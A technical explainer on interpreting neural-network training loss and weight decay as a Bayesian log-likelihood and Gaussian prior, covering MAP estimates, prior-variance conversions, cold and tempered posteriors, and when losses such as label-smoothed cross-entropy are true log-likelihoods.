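# Weight decay as a Gaussian prior and training loss as a log-likelihood: what the correspondence does and does not license

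## What does it mean to read a training loss as a posterior?

Training a neural network usually means searching for weights that minimise the average error on a set of examples plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. A Bayesian instead begins with a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it on the data, and can then look for the most probable weights. Under conditions that many common training set-ups meet, the two procedures optimise the same expression, up to a constant factor and an added constant. The penalty on large weights then corresponds to a prior belief that weights are small, and the error on the examples corresponds to the evidence. Many researchers therefore describe an ordinary trained network in Bayesian terms, although the algebra doesn't settle how much that description explains about real networks.

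### The network and its loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form, in which an input passes through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. The weights form one long vector $w$. Given an architecture, $w$ determines the function, so the output for an input $x$ is written $f_w(x)$.

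Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. The per-sample loss $\ell_i(w)$ is the penalty that the network receives on example $i$. The usual training objective averages these losses and adds an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of squared weights:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The practitioner chooses the coefficient $\lambda$. Gradient descent then lowers $L$ by computing its slope with respect to every weight and taking a small step downhill; the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation on a large dataset. The penalty contributes $2\lambda w$ to the slope, so each step multiplies the weights by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ and adds the correction from the data. This shrinkage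 is called weight decay, and under plain gradient descent it is equivalent to the L2 penalty.

The usual reason for the penalty is to reduce overfitting, where a network fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new cases. This explanation doesn't involve probability. In an early experiment, described in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Radford Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units on 200 noisy examples of a "robot arm" problem, which maps two input numbers to two output coordinates. Without weight decay, the error on separate test cases fell at first and then rose as training went on. With well-chosen decay constants, there was no need to stop training early.

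### From Bayes' rule to the training objective

Probability enters when one treats the network's output as a distribution over labels. The network with weights $w$ then assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ to each possible label. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that it gives to the labels actually observed, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the dataset $D$. If the labels are independent of one another once the inputs and weights are known, the likelihood is a product over examples, and the derivation takes four lines:

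$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w) + \text{const}$$

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) + \frac{1}{2s^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) + \frac{1}{2ns^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

The second line takes minus the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The third sets each per-sample loss equal to minus the log-probability of the observed label and gives every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$, whose negative logarithm is quadratic. The fourth divides by $n$ to give the training objective, with $\lambda = 1/(2ns^2)$. The constants contain every term that does not depend on $w$, including the normalising factor in Bayes' rule, which nobody can compute for a deep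 network but which minimisation does not need.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, start from the regularised average loss and recover it by dividing the negative log posterior by $n$. Dividing by $n$ doesn't change which weights are best, but the posterior is proportional to the exponential of minus the summed loss. Exponentiating minus the average loss instead gives a much flatter distribution.

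For classification, the substitution in the third line is exact. The network produces one score $o_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p(y=k \mid x,w) = e^{o_k}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$. The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, which is by definition a negative log-likelihood. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

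Squared error takes one more assumption. Suppose each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = \frac{(y_i - f_w(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

and since the last term does not involve $w$, it joins the constants. Multiplying the whole objective by $2\sigma^2$ gives the familiar mean squared error plus $(\sigma^2/ns^2)\lVert w\rVert^2$. The training recipe therefore fixes only the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. That ratio is enough to locate the best weights, but the width of the posterior depends on both variances, and the recipe leaves one of them open. Some networks predict the noise variance as well as the mean. In that case the logarithmic term depends on the weights and has to stay in the loss, as it does in the version that *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification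 techniques in deep learning* (2025) gives for medical pulse signals.

The weights with the highest posterior density are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. By the fourth line, these weights also minimise $L$. Without the penalty, the same argument gives the maximum-likelihood estimate.

### Why a Bayesian would average

A posterior is a whole distribution, and the MAP estimate is one point of it. To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian uses every weight vector in proportion to its posterior probability:

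$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

This is the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average. The integral has no closed form for a deep network, so in practice one draws several weight vectors from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and averages the probabilities they give.

A toy network with a single weight shows the difference. It outputs $w$ whatever the input, the noise and prior variances are both 1, and the four observed labels average 2. The penalised loss is smallest at $w = 1.6$, because the prior pulls the estimate from 2 towards zero. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on 1.6 with variance 0.2. Plugging in the MAP estimate gives a forecast for the next label with variance 1, from the noise alone. The posterior predictive has the same centre but a variance of 1.2, because it includes the remaining uncertainty about $w$. George and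 Xu (2010), in *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation*, attribute the weakness of plug-in forecasts to treating the estimated parameter as if it were known.

A theorem supports the preference for averaging. *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors* (Bolik and Hofmann, 2024) states it and credits it to James Aitchison, who published it in 1975. Suppose someone draws $w$ from the prior, generates the training labels and one further label $y^*$ from the network with those weights, and shows a forecaster everything except $w$ and $y^*$. The forecaster must announce a distribution $q$ and is scored by $\log q(y^*)$. Given the training data, $y^*$ follows the posterior predictive by construction, so announcing any other $q$ lowers the expected score by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive to $q$. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never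 negative and is zero only when they agree.

When the prior and likelihood are both right, the posterior predictive has the best expected log score of any forecast, including those that don't use a posterior. A Bayesian therefore expects a temperature of $T = 1$ to work best. The temperature divides the log-posterior, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. The guarantee holds on average over weights drawn from the prior, so another forecast may do better for a particular $w$. It also assumes that the forecaster can compute the integral over weights that defines the posterior predictive.

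Averaging over the posterior helps more when the data leave the parameters more uncertain. In the one-weight example, it improves the expected log score by less than 0.01 over the MAP forecast. Bolik and Hofmann simulated a two-dimensional Gaussian with five unknown parameters and compared plug-in forecasts from maximum likelihood with a Bayesian predictive distribution whose prior was chosen for its worst-case guarantee. With four observations, the expected shortfall against a forecaster who knows the truth was about 49.5 for the plug-in method and 0.84 for the Bayesian one. With ten observations, the figures were 0.55 and 0.27. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, which is one reason averaging looked so promising for them.

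Wenzel and colleagues tested the prediction about temperature. They generated synthetic data from small networks whose weights were drawn from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. They then sampled the posterior with two algorithms, and both predicted best at $T = 1$. On real images and text, they found that lower temperatures did better.

A model of real data may be misspecified, meaning that its assumed likelihood or prior does not match the process that produced the data. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, defines misspecification for the likelihood, as the case where no setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. In one of his examples, a straight-line model assumes a fixed noise level lower than the noise in the data. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best single line and the forecasts stay too narrow, although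 a spread-out mixture of lines would match the data better. Such concentration is the desired outcome in standard theory. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that the existing consistency theorems for wrong models all describe a posterior that concentrates around the distribution closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Masegosa argues that the closest single model can differ from the best average of models, and that the Bayesian posterior targets the closest single model.

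The prior can also be wrong, even when some weight vector fits the truth perfectly. The theorem then still holds for problems drawn from that prior, but those may look nothing like the actual problem. Neal (2022) says in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that a Bayesian network should not overfit, regardless of the amount of data, provided that its designer has chosen the model and the prior well.

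### How the reading became conventional

The correspondence entered neural network research in the early 1990s. In *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), Buntine and Weigend interpreted the penalty term as "a form of prior probability" and used approximate Bayesian methods to prune weights and put error bars on predictions. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), MacKay argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, and he used Bayesian model comparison to choose the strength of weight decay. Neal's robot-arm paper replaced these earlier Gaussian approximations with sampling. Each run took 500,000 gradient evaluations, or about four hours on his machine, and the averaged output of 250 sampled networks had a slightly lower test error than any he had reached by conventional training. He developed the approach at length in his book *Bayesian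 Learning for Neural Networks* (1996).

All of these authors used the correspondence to move beyond the single trained network. They took for granted that weight decay looks like a Gaussian prior, and argued that anyone who accepts this should also use the rest of the posterior. The more modest reading, that training finds the MAP weights, spread just as fast. In 1993 Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, already called it the "conventional" justification of network training, and objected that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function. Hinton (2013), in *The Origin of Variational Bayes*, taught students that standard L2 weight decay implicitly assumes a zero-mean Gaussian prior, and *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) still introduces weight decay this way.

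### Three claims

Reading a training loss as a posterior covers three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the negative log-posterior, divided by $n$, equals the training objective up to a constant. This follows by algebra, provided that the per-sample loss is the negative logarithm of a genuine probability, the labels are independent given the inputs and weights, and the penalty is the plain quadratic with a coefficient that matches the prior.

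*laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximating posteriors, gives the usual account that minimising the regularised loss "corresponds to finding a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate". The minimum of that loss is the highest point of the posterior, but training may not reach it. A training run starts from random weights, follows noisy gradients, often rescales them, and stops after a finite time. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the trained network is the MAP estimate, because that also depends on the algorithm and the shape of the loss.

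The strongest claim is about the posterior as a whole, and it has two versions. In the descriptive version, the posterior describes which networks training tends to produce. For example, in *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on the theory of learning in networks, the posterior "represents ensembles of trained networks". The derivation there assumes Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, run to equilibrium. In the version about belief, the posterior gives the confidence one should have in each possible network, and hence in each prediction, given the data. This version rests on Aitchison's theorem and requires the prior and likelihood to be at least roughly right, but it doesn't depend on what SGD does. One can test the descriptive version by comparing the posterior with networks from many separate training runs, and the version about belief by measuring how good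 the predictions averaged over the posterior are on held-out data.

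## How does a weight decay setting become a prior variance?

The derivation ended with $\lambda = 1/(2ns^2)$, which rearranges to $s^2 = 1/(2n\lambda)$. We can therefore calculate the prior variance from the L2 coefficient and the number of training examples, provided we know what the coefficient multiplies. Papers and software differ on this. Many write the penalty as $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$, because the half cancels in the gradient and the penalty then multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Some also sum the per-sample losses instead of averaging them.

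The same method works for every convention. Rescale the objective until the data term is the plain sum of negative log-probabilities, then set the coefficient of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ equal to $1/(2s^2)$. For an averaged loss with the penalty $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$, this means multiplying by $n$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w) + \frac{n\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{n\lambda}{2} = \frac{1}{2s^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n\lambda}.$$

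| Data term | Penalty | Prior variance $s^2$ | With $\lambda = 0.002$, $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(n\lambda)$ | 0.01 |
| Average | $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(2n\lambda)$ | 0.005 |
| Sum | $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/\lambda$ | 500 |
| Sum | $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $1/(2\lambda)$ | 250 |

Confusing the two forms of the penalty puts the prior variance off by a factor of 2, and confusing an average loss with a summed one puts it off by a factor of $n$, here 50,000. For mean squared error with the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, the prior variance is $s^2 = \sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, so the conversion also needs the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

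In all these formulas, $n$ is the size of the training set, even when each step uses a small batch. The average loss on a random batch estimates the average over the whole dataset, so the formulas don't depend on the batch size. Wenzel and colleagues weight the log-prior by $1/n$ in their sampler, whatever the batch size.

The prior implied by a fixed $\lambda$ therefore depends on the size of the dataset. If a practitioner collects ten times as much data and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, the implied prior variance falls to a tenth. Keeping the same prior would mean dividing $\lambda$ by ten. When Wenzel and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes, they held the prior variance at 1 by minimising the negative log-posterior divided by $n$, so the coefficient changed with the size of the subset.

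### A worked example on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Wenzel and colleagues used it to compare posterior sampling with ordinary training, both on a 20-layer image classifier called ResNet-20. For the ordinary training they followed a published example from the Keras software library and used an L2 coefficient of 0.002. If that coefficient multiplies the squared norm, the implied prior variance is

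$$s^2 = \frac{1}{2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.002} = 0.005,$$

or a standard deviation of about 0.07. If it multiplies half the squared norm, the variance is 0.01. Their sampler used a prior variance of 1, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.00001 on the squared norm. The gap is large in practice: a single weight of 0.5 adds 25 to the negative log-posterior at variance 0.005, and 0.125 at variance 1.

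The two methods therefore had different objectives on CIFAR-10. SGD was maximizing a different posterior from the one the sampler explored, so a comparison of their test scores mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of a different prior. But this mismatch can't fully explain why the sampler did better at low temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues also varied the sampler's prior variance, including values of 0.001 and 0.01, and the best temperature was well below 1 for every value.

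On their other task, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, they gave the SGD baseline the same unit-variance prior as the sampler. The baseline overfitted, so they reported its best test results across all passes through the data. So even when the objectives match, the network being compared may not be the MAP estimate.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) list their settings on a different scale, apparently for summed rather than averaged losses. They trained a similar network on 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 images and report a weight decay of 10 and an initial step size of 0.0000003 for SGD. That step size is equivalent to 0.012 on an averaged loss, which is an unremarkable learning rate. If the loss were averaged, the weight decay would mean a prior variance of about 0.000002, which would force almost every weight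 to zero. On the summed scale, with the half in the penalty, it means a variance of 1/10, compared with 1/5 for their sampler. They tuned the two settings separately for validation accuracy, so the trained network and the posterior again had different priors, though the variances differed only by a factor of 2.

### What the minimum leaves undetermined

Like the division by $n$ in the derivation, multiplying $L$ by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. Under plain gradient descent it need not even change the path, because dividing the learning rate by the same constant gives identical steps. The corresponding probability distribution does change. Every member of the family

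$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{nL(w)}{T}\right)$$

has its peak at the same weights. At $T=1$ this is the Bayes posterior. At $T=n$ it is the exponential of minus the average loss, and as $T$ approaches zero all the probability collects at the MAP estimate.

The earlier one-weight network had four labels averaging 2 and a posterior with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. At temperature $T$ the mean is still 1.6 and the variance is $0.2T$. The variance is therefore 0.8 if one exponentiates the average loss ($T=4$), and 0.05 at $T=1/4$. Someone who sees only the trained weight of 1.6 can't tell which of these distributions it came from.

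The sampler that Wenzel and colleagues used has the same structure. Each update combines a gradient with random noise, and $T$ affects only the size of the noise. Without the noise and two refinements that make the simulation more accurate, the algorithm is SGD with momentum. A training recipe without deliberate noise therefore has no setting that corresponds to $T$.

Setting $T=1$ is justified only if each per-sample loss is the negative logarithm of a probability the modeller believes, which the optimisation cannot establish. Cross-entropy has a natural scale because the softmax outputs are already probabilities, but squared error with an unstated noise variance does not. Lowering $T$ there gives the same distribution over weights as an ordinary Bayes posterior with noise variance $T\sigma^2$ and prior variance $Ts^2$, so a posterior that seems "too cold" can also be described as an ordinary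 posterior for data less noisy than first assumed.

### Cold and tempered posteriors

Suppose $T = 1/k$ for some whole number $k$. The cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $k$:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w \mid D) \propto \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\right]^{k} p(w)^{k}.$$

The bracketed part is the likelihood of a dataset in which every example appears $k$ times. At a temperature of 1/10, each photograph counts as ten independent photographs that happen to be identical. Wenzel and colleagues describe this as overcounting the data. The prior also narrows, because raising a Gaussian density with variance $s^2$ to the power $k$ gives, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian density with variance $s^2/k$.

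A tempered posterior repeats the data in the same way but leaves the prior alone:

$$p_{\text{tempered}}(w \mid D) \propto \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\right]^{k} p(w).$$

In the one-weight network with $k=4$, the cold posterior is the ordinary posterior for 16 labels averaging 2 and a prior variance of 1/4. Its mean is 1.6 and its variance is 0.05. The tempered posterior uses the same 16 labels but keeps the prior variance at 1, so its mean is 1.88 and its variance is 0.059. Both cooling and tempering narrow the distribution, but only tempering moves its peak towards the maximum-likelihood estimate of 2.

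Tempering therefore affects training, because minimising the negative log of a tempered posterior is the same as ordinary training with the L2 coefficient multiplied by $T$. A practitioner who cuts weight decay by a factor of ten can describe the change as using a prior with ten times the variance, or as keeping the old prior and counting the data ten times. Both descriptions give the same MAP estimate, but their posteriors differ in width.

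With Gaussian priors, one can rewrite any cold posterior as a tempered one. Laurence Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (not the Aitchison of the averaging theorem), gives the conversion:

$$s^2_{\text{cold}} = \frac{s^2_{\text{tempered}}}{T}.$$

A cold posterior with $T=1/100$ and prior variance 1 is the same distribution as a tempered posterior with $T=1/100$ and prior variance 0.01. A reported temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the prior variance and whether the posterior is cold or tempered. If two papers each report $T=1/100$ with a unit-variance prior, but one uses a cold posterior and the other a tempered one, their effective prior variances differ by a factor of 100.

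Which convention a paper uses usually depends on its method. Aitchison notes that papers which sample the posterior mostly use the cold version. The tempered version is typical of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by balancing fit to the data against distance from the prior. Researchers using variational inference often give the distance term a weight below 1. Wenzel and colleagues collected examples with weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001 and showed that this weighting is equivalent to tempering the likelihood.

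Some of the low temperatures in the literature are accidental. In the same survey, Wenzel and colleagues trace one paper's temperature of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to an implementation mistake and report inadvertent tempering in the original code of another. They list the second paper at $T = 1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, which is equivalent to counting every example about 224 times. Its authors later added a study of tempering. Such errors are easy to miss because a network sampled at the wrong temperature still fits its training data well.

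Other researchers deliberately counted their data more than once. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. One of the surveyed papers counted its data five times for this reason, which gives $T=1/5$, and Wenzel and colleagues call that choice approximately justified. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation because the model in effect observes more data. This argument supports some $k$ above 1 but doesn't determine its value. The number of copies is too high because a flipped photograph carries less information than a new one.

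### The missing factor of n

Two papers from 2026 average the loss over the training examples but give the prior variance that is correct for a summed loss. In an appendix to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) write the objective as an average loss plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ and identify it with the negative log-posterior under a Gaussian prior of variance $1/(2\lambda)$. The correct variance is $1/(2n\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) state that a weight decay of $\lambda$ corresponds to a prior variance of $1/\lambda$ "when the NLL [negative log-likelihood] is averaged over N examples". With that averaging, the variance should be $1/(N\lambda)$.

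Weakening the likelihood makes either pairing exact. Exponentiating the negative of the averaged objective gives the stated prior times the likelihood raised to the power $1/n$, which is a tempered posterior with $T=n$. All $n$ examples together then count as much as one. In the one-weight network, a prior variance of 1 requires $\lambda = 1/4$ in the convention with the half. Leaving out $n$ would give $\lambda = 1$ and a trained weight of 1.0 instead of 1.6, as if there had been a single label of 2 instead of four labels averaging 2.

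Cullen and colleagues also mix the cold and tempered conventions by equating $\exp(-nL/T)$ with the product of an unchanged prior and the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$. That exponential contains a Gaussian of variance $T/(2n\lambda)$, which matches their stated prior only when $T=n$. The error has little effect on the paper's main theorems, which concern a measure of a solution's complexity and require only that the prior be a proper density, positive and continuous at the solution.

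Herbrich and colleagues omit the factor of $1/N$ in one experiment, which changes how one should read it. They compare a new algorithm for Bayesian networks with AdamW, a popular optimiser, on a regression problem with 200 examples. Their prior variances are roughly 1/6 to 1/8, from which they infer a matching weight decay of 6 to 8. The correct formula, $\lambda = 1/(N\sigma^2)$, gives 0.03 to 0.04. They use this formula later in the same appendix, for a different comparison. Any conversion to a Gaussian prior is rough here because AdamW shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient step.

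They tried weight decays of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, a range that includes both the intended and the corrected match. At a learning rate of 0.1, AdamW's median loss outside the training range was 8.05, 5.52, 4.07 and 4.08 respectively, against 0.80 for the new algorithm. The new algorithm therefore has a lower loss whichever value is treated as the match. AdamW's loss is close to its best at the paper's intended match, but the corrected match lies between 0.01 and 0.1, where AdamW does noticeably worse than with stronger decay.

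### Does the best weight decay match a sensible prior?

In practice, people choose weight decay by trying several values, which raises the question of whether the best value implies a believable prior. Aitchison says the best coefficient tends to be lower than untempered MAP inference suggests. He calls this "common knowledge" but says he knows of no good reference for it.

In one experiment, he took an 18-layer image classifier and removed its normalisation layers, which would otherwise have made the output insensitive to the size of the weights. He then trained it by MAP with a range of temperatures on the likelihood. Each weight had a prior variance of 2 divided by its fan-in (the number of inputs feeding the unit), which keeps signals at a similar scale from layer to layer. Low temperatures gave much better test results. Tempering multiplies the L2 coefficient by $T$, so the experiment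 was in effect a sweep over weight decay, and values far below the one the prior implies did best.

The remark depends heavily on the reference prior. The coefficient of 0.002 in the CIFAR-10 baseline is 200 times larger than a unit-variance prior implies, but it is about right for Aitchison's prior. Most layers of ResNet-20 combine 3-by-3 patches from 16 to 64 channels, so their fan-in runs from 144 to 576 and their prior variance from 0.014 down to 0.0035. The baseline's implied variance of 0.005 falls inside that range.

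Separately tuned settings don't differ in a consistent direction either. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues got the best results with a prior variance of 1/10 for SGD and 1/5 for their sampler, so the stronger penalty worked better for SGD. On film reviews the order reversed, with a weight decay of 3 for SGD (a variance of 1/3) and a prior variance of 1/40 for the sampler. They also found that the sampler performed well over a wide range of prior variances, so its best value is only loosely determined. In the regression experiment of Herbrich and colleagues, the best weight decays were well above the corrected match, but the network had 83 weights and the comparison used inputs outside the training range. Aitchison's own experiment with fan-in priors directly supports his remark, but these other results give little reason to treat it as a general rule.

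## When is a per-sample loss a log-likelihood?

Every conversion from weight decay to a prior variance assumes that the other half of the objective, the per-sample loss, is the negative logarithm of a probability. One can check this without any data. Take an input $x$, compute the exponential of minus the loss for every label that could occur, and add up the results:

$$Z(x,w) = \sum_{y} e^{-\ell(w;\,x,\,y)} .$$

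For numerical labels, an integral replaces the sum. If the total $Z$ does not depend on the weights, then $e^{-\ell}/Z$ is a probability distribution over labels, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. If $Z$ depends on the weights, dividing by it changes the objective.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give this test as a corollary of a slightly more permissive theorem, which also allows the loss to contain a term that depends on the label but not on the weights. Normalising the posterior cancels such a term, so a loss can fail the simple test and still be equivalent to a log-likelihood. Ruling out equivalence requires showing that no choice of fixed positive factors, one per label, would make the total constant.

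### Cross-entropy and squared error

Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood because the exponential of minus the loss is the softmax probability of the observed label, and the softmax probabilities sum to 1 for any weights. Squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$ is also a negative log-likelihood, up to an additive constant, if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is fixed. The integral of $e^{-(y-f_w(x))^2/2\sigma^2}$ over all $y$ is then $\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$ for any weights, because changing $f_w(x)$ moves the centre of the bell curve without changing the area under it.

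If the network also predicts the noise level, the area depends on the weights, so the loss is a log-likelihood only if it includes the logarithmic term. Without that term, the network could lower its loss on every example just by predicting more noise. McAlinn and Takanashi use a similar case as their first example of a loss that isn't a log-likelihood.

Squared error is a negative log-likelihood, up to an additive constant, at any positive scale, because rescaling it only changes the implied noise variance. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) uses this fact to analyse tempered posteriors. Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood at only one scale. Doubling it squares the predicted probabilities, and the sum of the squares depends on the prediction. The sum is 0.82 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but 0.5 for probabilities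 of 0.5 and 0.5, so no single constant can normalize both.

The table gives the total $Z$ for four losses in a two-class problem, at two values of the probability the network assigns to the first class.

| Per-sample loss | $Z$ at 0.5 | $Z$ at 0.9 | Log-likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Cross-entropy, doubled | 0.5 | 0.82 | No |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 | 1 | 0.918 | No |
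| Squared error on the class probabilities | 1.213 | 1.178 | No |

The last row shows that the result depends on which labels are possible. Squared error is a log-likelihood for labels that can be any real number, but not for labels that can only be 0 or 1.

The second row matters for cold and tempered posteriors. Wilson and Izmailov argued that a posterior with a tempered likelihood is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that this leaves out the normalising term, which depends on the weights. They found one way to make the argument work for classification, by adding a label that never occurs and giving it the missing probability. At $T = 1/2$ and a predicted probability of 0.9, the real labels get 0.81 and 0.01, and the added label gets 0.18. They dismissed the device as "entirely non-Bayesian" because the model assigns probability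 to an event that its designer knows cannot happen.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a classifier towards slightly uncertain targets. With $K$ classes and smoothing $\alpha$, the formula in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) gives the correct class a target of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class $\alpha/K$. For two classes and smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the first class, the total over both labels is

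$$Z = p^{0.95}(1-p)^{0.05} + p^{0.05}(1-p)^{0.95}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the two terms sum to 1. At $p = 0.9$ they are 0.806 and 0.112, which sum to 0.918, and at $p = 0.99$ the sum is 0.799. Multiplying each label's term by a fixed constant can't keep the sum at 1 for every $p$, because both terms go to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Normalising the loss would undo the smoothing. For any number of classes,

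$$e^{-\ell} = p_y^{\,1-\alpha}\,\prod_{k} p_k^{\,\alpha/K},$$

and the product on the right is the same whichever label is correct. Dividing by $Z$ therefore removes it and leaves $p_y^{1-\alpha}/\sum_k p_k^{1-\alpha}$, which is an ordinary softmax with every score multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Its negative logarithm is plain cross-entropy on slightly smaller scores, and like any cross-entropy it keeps falling as the correct class approaches probability 1. The smoothed loss is lowest at 0.95. The property that practitioners want from label smoothing thus comes entirely from the part that isn't a likelihood.

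One could instead move $Z$ into the prior and interpret label smoothing as a preference for unconfident networks. The algebra works, but the resulting "prior" contains a factor $Z(x_i, w)$ for each training input, so it changes with every added example and can't be written down before seeing the data.

*Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues, 2020) treats the smoothed target itself as the observation. A label can then be any list of class probabilities, so the test requires integrating over all such lists. For two classes the integral is $(2p-1)/\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.364 at $p=0.9$ and tends to 0.5 as $p$ approaches 0.5. Because this value depends on $p$, the loss fails here as well. The paper restores a proper likelihood by adding the logarithm of the integral to the loss.

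On CIFAR-10, the corrected loss helped only when the network had little other regularisation. Without dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation, its test accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary label smoothing and 86.8% with no label smoothing. With all three regularisers, the accuracies were 89.0%, 89.1% and 89.5% respectively. The corrected loss is a log-likelihood, but for a model with continuous targets, whereas smoothed targets take only $K$ values. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and report that adding noise to the targets made little difference.

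The problem also arises without label smoothing. *Towards noise contrastive estimation with soft targets for conditional models* (2024) lists two other common sources of fractional targets: knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's predicted probabilities, and MixUp, a data augmentation technique that also spreads a target over several classes.

### When can the losses be added?

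The normalisation test covers one example at a time. For the sum of the losses over a dataset to be a negative log-likelihood, the labels must also be independent of one another given the inputs and the weights. Two photographs of cats can both have the label "cat" without violating this condition. It fails when one label carries information about another beyond what the inputs and the weights provide.

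Normalisation depends only on the loss formula, but conditional independence is an assumption about the data. A sum of normalised losses is always the negative log-likelihood of a model in which the labels are conditionally independent. If the real labels aren't, combining this likelihood with a prior still gives the correct posterior for that model, but the model is misspecified.

Duplicated data are the simplest case. If a dataset contains two copies of the same labelled photograph, the second label is certain given the first, so it should add nothing to the loss, but the usual sum counts it in full. A temperature of $1/k$ is equivalent to repeating the data $k$ times, so if every example accidentally appears five times, the result is the tempered posterior with $T=1/5$, while the analyst believes that $T=1$. In the one-weight network from earlier, copying each of the four labels once moves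 the posterior mean from 1.6 to 1.78 and reduces the variance from 0.2 to 0.11. If some examples have many copies and others have none, no single temperature corrects the error.

With an averaged loss and a fixed weight decay, copying every example equally often does not change the trained network, because the average stays the same, but it does change the implied prior. Suppose a folder of 50,000 files contains five copies each of 10,000 photographs. With a coefficient of 0.002 on the squared norm, the prior variance is 0.005 if $n$ is the number of files, and 0.025 if $n$ is the number of distinct photographs. Only the second variance corresponds to the evidence collected.

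Batch normalisation also connects examples, because it rescales the values inside a network using their mean and standard deviation over the current batch. A value of 3 becomes 1 in a batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, but 0 in a batch with mean 3. The prediction for one photograph therefore depends on the other photographs in the batch, so the weights and the input alone no longer determine $p(y \mid x, w)$. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in their image classifier with a layer that normalises each input separately.

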